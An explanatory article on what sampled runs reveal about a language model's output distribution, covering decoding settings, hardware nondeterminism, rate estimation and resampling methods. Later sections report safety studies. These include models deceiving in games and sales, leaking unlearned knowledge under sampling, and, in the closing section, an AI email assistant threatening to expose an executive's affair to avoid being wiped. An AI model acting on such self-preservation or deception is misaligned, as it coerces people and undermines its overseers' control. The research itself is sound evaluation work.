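# Evaluating a language model from sampled outputs: what a finite number of runs shows about the distribution its weights define

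## How a model's weights define a distribution over outputs

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. Anyone who tests a model, for safety or for skill, has to draw conclusions about its general behaviour from a limited number of these answers, often just one per question. This is a sampling problem, and as with an opinion poll, it helps to be clear about what population the sample comes from.

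For a language model, the population being sampled is a probability distribution over whole outputs. The model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts, determine this distribution together with a few settings the operator chooses.

### From next tokens to whole outputs

The pieces of text are called tokens. They may be characters, parts of words or whole words, and the modeller chooses which, as *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) notes. Current systems mostly use parts of words and have large vocabularies. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) gives a vocabulary of 199,997 tokens for OpenAI's tokeniser.

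At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive numbers that sum to 1. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as this map from a context to a probability distribution over the next token. One token is an end marker, and the output stops when the model draws it.

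To get from next tokens to whole outputs, write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of an output y, end marker included. The chain rule of probability gives

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

or, more briefly, the product over t of p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens). Models that generate text this way are autoregressive: each token depends on the ones before it. The chain rule assumes nothing about language and holds for any joint distribution. There is one technical wrinkle. Some sets of next-token probabilities put part of their weight on outputs that never end, so the finite outputs sum to less than 1. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, report that common models meet known criteria for avoiding this, and evaluators cap the length of outputs anyway.

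A small example shows the product at work. Suppose that on some prompt the first token can only be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. After A there are three possible continuations, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After B there are two, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The possible outputs form a tree with five leaves:

| Output | First token | Continuation | Probability of the output |
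|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A (0.6) | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| A2 | A (0.6) | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| A3 | A (0.6) | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| B1 | B (0.4) | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| B2 | B (0.4) | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The five probabilities sum to 1. The most probable output, B1, begins with the less probable first token, so the most probable first token doesn't always lead to the most probable output. Suppose B2 is the unwanted behaviour, such as revealing a password despite an instruction in the prompt to keep it secret. Its probability is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, or one output in 25 on average.

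### Easy to sample, easy to score, impossible to list

Sampling from the tree means walking down it once. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, splits each step into the next-token distribution and a sampling function, which takes that distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. In the example, suppose numbers up to 0.6 select A and larger ones select B, and that after B, numbers up to 0.9 select B1 and larger ones select B2. The random numbers 0.71 and 0.95 then produce B2, the leaked password, while 0.71 and 0.50 produce the harmless B1. For a given model and prompt, the random numbers determine the output, and new independent numbers give a new independent draw from the same distribution.

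The same method can score a text that somebody else wrote. An evaluator feeds in the prompt and the text, then multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the text. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that this takes a single forward pass, meaning the data goes through the network once. The probability of B2 in the example can therefore be computed without sampling.

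Evaluators sample outputs partly because companies often withhold the token probabilities of their closed models, and Wagner and Abend note that sampling can still approximate them. The main reason, though, is that evaluators rarely care about the probability of one exact string. If an output has 100 tokens and each had probability 0.9, the probability of that exact output is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Probabilities this small are normal for long texts and are almost no guide to how often the model shows the behaviour in the text, because the same behaviour can be worded in an enormous number of ways.

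Jones and colleagues faced this problem when they measured how readily models give instructions for making dangerous substances. They could compute the probability of one specific sentence containing the instructions, compute the probability of one informative keyword within that sentence, or sample outputs and check whether the keyword appeared anywhere. Scoring the sentence was efficient but might not reflect how likely the model was to give useful instructions in some form. Sampling came closest to what they wanted to measure but required the most computation. They used computed probabilities for most of their experiments.

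Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so unless the decoding settings exclude some tokens, every finite string of tokens also has a positive probability, including nonsense and instructions for making a bomb. *DiffSampling* (2025) similarly notes that a text may get a non-zero score even if it should have zero probability for the purpose of generation. Since a model could therefore produce almost any given text, it is more useful to ask how often it would.

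In principle, one could compute the probability of a bad output exactly by listing every output and adding up the probabilities of the bad ones. With five leaves this takes a moment. With 199,997 tokens there are already about 40 billion strings of length two, and about 10⁵³⁰ of length 100. Nazeri and colleagues put the number of leaves in the full tree on the order of |V|ᴸ, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and L the length of the output. This number doesn't depend on how many weights the model has, so a small model's outputs are no easier to enumerate than a large one's. Exact sums are possible for some much simpler language models, such as probabilistic finite-state automata, if the quantity being summed also splits into additive parts. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) mention these exceptions in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*,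 but modern models rarely allow a closed-form answer.

Adding up the probabilities of the bad outputs found so far gives a lower bound on the total probability that the model produces a bad output. Nazeri and colleagues base their method on this fact.

### When the model acts in an environment

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, and reads the results. What happens in a run therefore depends partly on the environment. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model reads the task and the current page, then outputs a text action such as a search or a click on "buy now". The environment returns the next page, a reward and a signal of whether the episode is over.

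Write oₜ for the observation at turn t, aₜ for the action, and hₜ for everything the agent has seen and done up to and including oₜ. The probability of a whole sequence is

p(o₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × p(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × …

The π terms come from the model, and each is itself a product over tokens, since the action is text. The other terms come from the environment. (Liu and colleagues write the formula with the environment's hidden state spelled out, for instance things in the shop's database that no page displays, and then average over it. The result is the same.)

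An evaluator with access to the weights can compute the π terms but usually has no formula for the environment's terms. If the environment responds to each action in exactly one way, as *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) assumes, its terms all equal 1 and the only source of chance is the model. Live websites can respond to the same action in different ways. In both cases, the distribution depends on the environment as well as the weights, so the same weights would define a different distribution in a shop with different pages.

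Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they act. In the set-up of *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries*, the model samples this reasoning first and then samples the action given the reasoning, so the reasoning tokens are part of the sequence and their probabilities belong in the product. Scoring therefore can't give the probability of an action given the history alone, because that probability is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could have led to the action, and there are too many to add up. Sampling the reasoning also adds many more points where runs can diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that agents' attempts at the same coding task often diverge within the first few percent of tokens.

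### Policies, runs and judges

The symbol π stands for policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a map from the history of an interaction to a probability distribution over actions, and for language-model agents it equates the policy with the model's parameters. But settings such as temperature, which makes sampling more or less random, alter the distribution without changing the weights. Herbold and Lemmerich observe that a different temperature in effect gives a different language model. The policy is therefore best defined as the weights plus the decoding settings, which together assign a probability to every possible output in every context.

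A run is one output sampled from a policy. For an agent, a run is one complete sequence of actions and observations, also called a trajectory or rollout. A repeat is another run on the same prompt or task with the same settings.

A judge then decides whether each run shows the behaviour in question, in the simplest case by returning 1 for yes and 0 for no. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a program that looks for forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The judge's criteria determine what counts as the behaviour. For example, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a judge model that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted an output as harmful if it scored 0.75 or more. With a threshold of 0.5, every rate they measured would have been the same or higher.

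### The rate to be estimated

With a policy, a prompt x and a judge J in place, the central quantity is the per-prompt rate p(x): the probability that one run on x shows the behaviour. (It is not the probability of the prompt itself, despite the look of the notation.) Formally,

p(x) = Σ p(y | x) × J(y), summed over all outputs y

which is the expected value of the judge's verdict. In the example the judge returns 0 for four outputs and 1 for B2, so the sum is 0.04. Jones and colleagues call this quantity the elicitation probability and Angell and colleagues call it query risk; the definitions match.

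Each run gets a verdict of 0 or 1, but the true rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the example, the true leak rate is 0.04 whatever a single run shows, and an evaluator who runs it once will see no leak 96% of the time. The standard way to estimate the rate is to sample many runs and average the verdicts, which statisticians call the Monte Carlo method. Re and colleagues treat the general case, in which any numerical function of the output can replace the judge. Averaging that function's values can estimate, for example, the chance that a detector recognises a text as watermarked.

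Tests normally use more than one prompt. The prompt distribution is the population of prompts or tasks that the evaluator assumes the test prompts come from, and the average rate is p(x) averaged over that population. Angell and colleagues treat variation across inputs and variation across outputs as two separate axes of safety testing. They criticize existing evaluations for mostly exploring the first while sampling only one or a few outputs per prompt.

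Two policies can have the same average leak rate but behave differently across prompts. A policy that leaks the password at a rate of 0.04 on every prompt has an average rate of 0.04, and so does one that leaks at a rate of 0.40 on one prompt in ten and never on the rest. A developer would want to fix these two policies in quite different ways, but couldn't distinguish them from the average rate alone.

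The average also depends on the population of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume for their forecasts that test prompts and real-world prompts come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that this assumption can fail. A benchmark of a few hundred questions that researchers wrote by hand may not be representative of what users will type.

### Output probability and belief

All of these are probabilities of producing text, and they need not match what the model "believes", if that word applies. Wagner and Abend argue this with the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model predicting the next toss will be right most often if it always answers "heads", so a model trained for accuracy should put an output probability of 1 on heads even if it represents the coin's bias perfectly. A model that imitates the text it learned from may instead favour "heads" merely because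 people write the word more often. We can't read the model's estimate of the coin's bias from its output probability in either case.

Their other example is a model that answers "Earth is flat" in 10% of its runs. About nine in ten users get some other answer and the rest get a confident falsehood, but none of them sees the model express 10% doubt about the planet's shape. Wagner and Abend argue that output probabilities would equal the probabilities of events only if the model had correct estimates and sampled its answers in proportion to them, which makes little sense when the goal is to be right. They recommend asking the model to state a probability in words or figures instead, though they concede that these stated probabilities are often badly calibrated too. Theirs is a position paper, and plenty of published work does treat token probabilities as confidence, but the coin argument doesn't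 depend on experimental evidence.

None of this is a problem for an evaluator who counts leaked passwords. The 0.04 in the example measures how often the policy emits the password, which is what the evaluator wants to know. It would be a mistake to read it as a 4% inclination to leak or 4% confidence that leaking is right.

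## How decoding settings change the distribution that is tested

A model's weights determine a score for each possible next token, but the operator chooses how the program turns those scores into a token. The best-known setting is temperature, written T. The program divides every score z by T before applying the softmax, so token i gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. At T = 0.5 this squares the probabilities before rescaling, so a token that was 9 times as probable as another becomes 81 times as probable. At T = 2 it becomes only 3 times as probable. As T approaches 0, the most probable token's probability approaches 1. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software treats "temperature 0" as greedy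 decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

The other common setting is truncation. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stochastic CHAOS* that the inventors of nucleus sampling found greedy text repetitive and showed that their method produced text closer to human writing.

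### The same tree under four settings

The tree of five outputs from the previous section shows how much these settings matter. B2 is again the leaked password.

| Output | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1, top-p 0.85 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.24 | 0.326 | 0.24 | 1 |
| A2 | 0.18 | 0.183 | 0.18 | 0 |
| A3 | 0.18 | 0.183 | 0.18 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.36 | 0.304 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B2 (leak) | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

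At T = 0.5, the chance of starting with B falls from 0.4 to 0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.308. The chance of the leak after B falls from 0.1 to 0.01 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.012. Multiplying the two gives 0.0038, so the policy leaks about once in 270 runs instead of once in 25.

With top-p at 0.85, the program keeps both first tokens, because A has a probability of only 0.6. After B, however, the harmless continuation has a probability of 0.9, which is more than 0.85, so the program discards the leak. A million runs at this setting would show no leak. Raising top-p to 0.95 would bring the leak rate back to 4%.

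Greedy decoding takes A and then A1 on every run, so it never produces the leak. It also never produces B1, the most probable output at temperature 1, because B1 starts with the less probable first token.

Lowering the temperature can make a model less safe. If A1 were the leak, its rate would rise from 24% at T = 1 to 33% at T = 0.5 and 100% under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding follows a single path through the tree for each prompt, so the prompt's measured rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that path contains the leak.

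The leak rates of 4%, 0.4% and 0 are all correct, but they belong to different policies that share the same weights. A tester who wants to know what users will experience needs to test with the settings users will get. If a developer lets customers choose the temperature, the tester has several policies to test.

### Greedy tests compared with sampled ones

Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, and switching to sampling can have little effect on average scores. In *EVALOOOP* (2025), a programming benchmark, 13 models averaged 6.38 with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling, and the benchmark adopted greedy decoding because it is more reproducible. However, *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found notable gaps on most of the benchmarks it covered, usually in favour of greedy decoding. An average score can also hide a behaviour that appears in one run in 25, which matters if a single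 occurrence does harm, as when a model leaks a password.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) examined how decoding affects tests of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They asked questions about the Harry Potter books to a version of Llama 2 that earlier researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the question's keyword. Under greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten everything. When they sampled 1,024 answers per question, each 64 tokens long, with top-p at 0.9, some answers were correct. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the leak rate was above 10%.

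That 10% is an upper bound, but the measured rates can't have been far below it. With 1,024 samples per question and 99% confidence, the bound passes 10% only if roughly 80 runs, or about 8%, leak, so a greedy test that finds no leak on such a question is badly misleading.

Their second test used Phi-1.5, a small model, and TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true answer. On one question they examined closely, pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but very different distributions over 1,024 samples. Across the whole dataset, greedy testing did better than the paper's abstract suggests. For two of the methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, the greedy score matched the average of the sampled scores, but it didn't show the considerable spread around that average. This spread matters for private information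 because a user who keeps asking will eventually get one of the answers that reveal more.

To test alignment, Scholten and colleagues gave Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. A classifier scored the answers for toxicity. On the request they plotted, the average toxicity of 1,024 sampled answers was well above that of the greedy answer for all three models. Across all 100 requests, the models generally looked robust under greedy decoding but not under sampling. The results are plotted and described without exact rates. The models are small and old, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems.

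Greedy decoding can err in either direction in the tree, but here it made unlearning look more successful than it was, probably because developers train against the most probable answer. Scholten and colleagues observe that unlearning methods typically concentrate on the greedy output. This can replace the top answer with a refusal or a wrong name but leave the old answer on a less probable branch, where only sampling will reach it.

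Their remedy targets that branch. During unlearning, they penalized the entropy of the next-token distribution (how spread out it is) on questions the model should forget. They also set the temperature to 0 whenever the model's average confidence in its tokens was above 0.9. Lowering the temperature for every question also reduced the variation in leakage, but it made the answers to unrelated questions less varied too.

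Greedy tests do catch some failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave safety prompts to a small open model, Gemma 3N, 100 times each at three temperatures. The model failed, for instance by giving a harmful answer, in about 5.5% of runs at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Full sampling at temperature 1.0 added only about two percentage points to the failure rate under greedy decoding at temperature 0.

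Broadwater treats the failures at temperature 0 as evidence that randomness persists even under cautious settings. The 5.5% figure can't establish this, because a prompt whose greedy answer is harmful will fail 100 times out of 100 without any randomness, and Broadwater doesn't count these prompts separately from ones that fail only sometimes. Both kinds probably exist. In a second experiment, Broadwater ran about 225 prompts three times each on four models at temperature 0. No failures occurred in 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, while several prompts failed all three times. In longer series of up to 100 runs per prompt, some prompts led a model to switch between refusing and complying under fixed settings, though Broadwater doesn't report how many.

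### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat

Some prompts give different outputs on different runs at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding always takes the top token, because of rounding in real hardware. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Computing a next-token score takes a vast number of additions. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

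*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the most likely token changed between two answers to the same question. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

To measure how much this matters, they ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups that in theory should all give the same output. The set-ups combined two types of GPU (the chips that run the model), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts processed together. They repeated each run in three number formats. BF16, the common choice, has 7 bits for the digits of a number, FP16 has 10 and FP32 has 23.

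The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. Across the 12 set-ups, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and 0 in FP32. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. The standard deviation of its answer length was about 9,200 tokens in BF16. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points in BF16. The text was much less stable than the score, with over 90% of MATH500 answers diverging somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Models that don't write out long reasoning mostly varied less, presumably because a short answer has fewer near-ties between possible next tokens.

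Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that passage and argues that scheduling is not the main cause. Its researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. They attribute the changes mainly to batch size. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and kernels, the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, can add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. So a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues hold under either explanation, since they changed the batch size and the hardware on purpose.

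Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where Feynman's birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in 8.

Greedy decoding switches to the second token only when rounding changes which token scores highest, so the two tokens must have had nearly equal probabilities. The rate of 8 in 1,000 for "New York City" therefore measures how often the server's conditions caused that switch, not the model's probability for the answer. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 doesn't estimate the distribution at temperature 1, even when the answers vary.

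### Fixes and their cost

FP32 removes most of the variation, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property called batch invariance. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the new kernels increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how this work was used to build a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models.

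The main obstacle since then has been slower generation. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can force a whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why people mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the software picks a different kernel when the batch changes. Their system fixes the values that this choice depends on. By their own measurements, it takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. The developer DeepSeek also claims minimal overhead for its own batch-invariant kernels in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

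Servers without such a fix still have the problem. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a standard SGLang server, the model's answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark, or 2.5%. Batch invariance makes the result of a request independent of other people's requests, but a different GPU or software version can still change the bits.

### Should tests be deterministic?

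The case for deterministic tests is mostly practical. An engineer who sees an alarming output wants to reproduce it exactly before trying to fix the model, and then to know that the next version behaves differently because of the fix. An outside auditor who reruns a test needs matching outputs to verify a developer's claims.

Joshi and colleagues grant that exact repetition is valuable for debugging and some audits, but they argue strongly against making it the default. A model defines a distribution over outputs, and they think that giving one fixed answer per prompt hides the rare dangerous outputs that a safety test should find. They prefer "distributional reproducibility", where individual answers may differ between runs but their frequencies stay stable across hardware and random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random number generator). They add that determinism helps attackers,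 because an exploit that works once will keep working.

Most of this criticism applies to greedy decoding. Little applies to batch-invariant kernels, which let an evaluator sample at temperature 1, record the seed of each run, and replay any run exactly. Xin and colleagues did this with models of up to 70 billion parameters. An evaluator can therefore draw 1,000 different answers and still reproduce the one that leaked a password.

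For evaluators without that machinery, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 if they can afford only one greedy run. They also warn that numerical noise forces evaluators who sample to do more runs, but their evidence for this is weaker. With 64 sampled runs per AIME problem, the reasoning model's average accuracy had a standard deviation across set-ups of 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, although they expected FP32 to vary less. Sampling noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 1.1 points with that many runs. When answers are sampled, a rounding difference mostly just replaces one random draw with another.

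Testing through a company's online interface gives the evaluator less control. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI lets users set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" outputs, and that providers may replace the model behind a name without announcing it. If that happens during a test, the earlier and later runs come from different policies even though the settings visible to the evaluator have not changed.

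## What one run shows about the model that produced it

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the password prompt once and the answer contains the password. The evaluator might draw any of four conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim about | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One run | This answer contains the password | The answer itself |
| One prompt | The policy leaks in 4% of runs on this prompt | Repeats on the prompt |
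| Many prompts | The policy leaks in 1% of runs on users' prompts, nearly all of them on a few prompts | Runs on many prompts, with repeats to show the spread |
| A set of runs | The policy's answers to this prompt contradict each other | At least two runs, usually many more |

More runs would not make the claim about the one answer any more certain, because a false answer is false even if the next thousand are true. The other three claims are about the policy, and the run is a single draw from it. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse in English. "The model leaked the password" reports an event, while "the model leaks passwords" implies a rate without stating it.

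Bias, diversity and consistency belong in the last row because they describe how runs relate to each other. A single answer can't show how much the model's answers vary or whether two users would get contradictory ones.

### A bias that no single run reveals

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested such a property. They told models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, A to D, and to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. They made 1,024 independent calls per model. A single reply such as "C" can't be faulted, because every server is an equally good choice. Strong models could also identify uniform random inspection as the best strategy.

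The replies were badly skewed overall. Google's Gemini-3.1 Pro chose C in 70.0% of calls, B in 29.7%, A in 0.2% and D in 0.1%. An attacker who watches the patrol will pick the server it inspects least and succeed with probability 1 − min(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of inspections that server i gets. An even patrol would limit the attacker's success rate to 75%. The attacker succeeds 99.9% of the time against Gemini-3.1 Pro and 96.6% of the time against Gemini-3 Flash.

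Twenty calls would usually be enough to reveal a bias this large. An even patrol of the four servers would have about a six-in-a-million chance of visiting only two of them in 20 calls, whereas Gemini-3.1 Pro would usually visit only two. The larger sample of 1,024 calls is useful for measuring how often the model visits the neglected servers, which the attacker cares about most.

Gu and colleagues also asked models for random digits, random numbers between 0 and 1, and draws from a normal distribution. They computed p-values for the results. A p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the samples came from the stated distribution. For the digits, all four reported models had p-values of about 10⁻²³⁵ or less. Even a small bias produces a tiny p-value when the sample is large enough, so the server frequencies are a better guide to the size of a bias.

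Changing the temperature didn't fix the problem. The order of the options also mattered. One model favoured "up" when the list began with "left, right", but favoured "left" and "right" when it began with "up, down".

For single digits, the researchers could also read the distribution directly by turning off the model's reasoning and checking the first token's probabilities. OLMo3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. Its base model, before the further training that made it a reasoning model, gave every digit between 6% and 14%. Gu and colleagues suggest that this further training may greatly amplify the bias.

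### Does one transcript prove that a model can do something?

Without truncation, every text has a positive probability, as noted earlier, so even a program that picked tokens uniformly at random could write a working computer virus. When people publish a striking transcript as proof that a model can do something, as they often do, the claim is therefore informative only if "can" means more than having a positive probability.

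A claim that a model "can" do something is informative only if it includes a rate or a threshold, such as "at least once in 100 runs on this prompt". The right threshold depends on the use. An attacker who can retry many times may need only one success in 1,000 runs, while a hospital that acts on every answer needs nearly all of them to be right.

With a threshold in place, one run provides evidence. Suppose the evaluator planned a single run and the model leaked the password. If the leak rate were below 5%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so 5% is a lower confidence bound at the 95% level. At that confidence level, the true rate could still be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

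This reasoning fails if somebody picked the transcript out of a pile. The chance that at least one of N runs shows a behaviour with per-prompt rate p is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 runs. A behaviour with a rate of 4% is practically certain to appear. A reader who sees only one transcript can't tell these cases apart, even though one behaviour is 400 times as common as the other. The reader also needs to know how many runs somebody searched to find the transcript, including any with other prompts or settings.

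Researchers often select transcripts for good reasons. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) wanted to know where in its written reasoning a model becomes likely to deceive. They built five situations in which deception is advantageous, including a bluffing card game and a used-car sale. They sampled several runs from the same starting state, and when they got both honest and deceptive runs, they kept one of each. About half of their 100,000 runs are therefore deceptive, regardless of how often the models actually deceive. Someone shown only one run from a pair would judge the model honest or deceptive depending on which run they saw.

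Still, a single bad transcript refutes any claim that the behaviour never happens. If the password was real, its owner should change it today, and the developer can start on a fix without knowing how often the behaviour occurs.

Reproducing the failure makes the evidence much stronger. If the evaluator reruns the prompt ten times with fresh random numbers and three answers leak, the leak rate is probably not tiny, since a rate below 8.7% would produce three or more leaks less than 5% of the time. Selection can't explain the result, because nobody picked these ten runs for their results. Replaying the original run with its recorded seed confirms that the transcript is genuine but adds no evidence about the leak rate, because it repeats the same draw. Ten clean reruns wouldn't prove that the leak was a fluke, since a model with a 4% leak rate produces ten clean runs about two times in three.

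### Resampling from inside a run

One run also can't test an explanation of why the model acted as it did. If a model writes "I must survive" and then blackmails somebody, the transcript doesn't show what would have happened without that sentence, so we can't tell from it whether the model blackmailed them in order to survive.

Resampling can show how a sentence in a run affects the distribution of outcomes. The evaluator fixes the text up to and including that sentence, samples many continuations and counts the outcomes. The evaluator then replaces the sentence, samples again and compares the frequencies. This works because a model's next-token probabilities depend only on the prompt and the text so far, so restoring the text restores the state of the run.

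In the tree of five outputs from the first section, the leak rate at temperature 1 is 4% before the first token. Writing B raises it to 10% and writing A lowers it to 0, so the choice between them makes a difference of ten percentage points. The rate at any point is the average of the rates after each possible next step, weighted by the probabilities of those steps. Before the first token, this is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 0 = 4%. So if one continuation raises the rate, at least one other must lower it.

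In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how GPT-3.5's distribution of final answers changes token by token. They took the greedy answer to each question and, at every position, sampled 30 continuations for each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. They then looked for abrupt changes in the distribution. The share of questions with at least one such change ranged from 0% on a coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of four names.

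On one film question, the correct answer was the most likely outcome until the wrong actress's name was sampled at token 34. From then on, the wrong answer was almost certain. The model's confidence appeared to be about 40% at the start of its answer and nearly 100% at the end. Some of the tokens that sharply changed the likely outcome were less obvious, such as an opening bracket.

With only 30 continuations, an estimated rate can have a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so some of the apparent movement is noise. To measure how much, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, drew up to 1,000 continuations per alternative token from two models with 8 billion parameters. As the number of samples S grew, the disagreement between independent estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, as pure sampling noise should. The curves became smooth nearly everywhere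 except at a few sharp forks, so the big forks are real but most of the small wobbles in low-sample plots are noise.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to sentences, which are easier to interpret than tokens. It studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect run per problem. For each sentence, it compared the final answers of 100 continuations that kept the sentence with those of continuations in which the model replaced it with one that had a different meaning. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. A calculation may be essential to the answer, but once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the calculation even if that sentence is replaced.

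### *Thought Branches*: stated reasons and removed steps

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) applies the method to a well-known safety scenario. A model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle, the new technology chief, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. In some runs, Alex threatens to expose the affair.

The study tested four reasoning models: two from the Qwen family, a Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. For each, it collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence of the reasoning. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

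The measure of a sentence's effect was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outcome distributions with and without that sentence. For distributions P and Q, this is the sum over outcomes of P × log(P/Q), which is zero when P and Q are identical.

Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may restate it two lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled from the sentence's position and searched the new text for a close paraphrase. If they found one, they resampled from there, and they repeated this until the idea no longer appeared. They define the sentence's resilience as the number of rounds this takes. They measured the sentence's effect using only continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

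Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient category in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them had an effect of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two possible outcomes, an effect of that size would be equivalent to moving a rate from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are closer to after-the-fact rationalization than to a cause of the blackmail.

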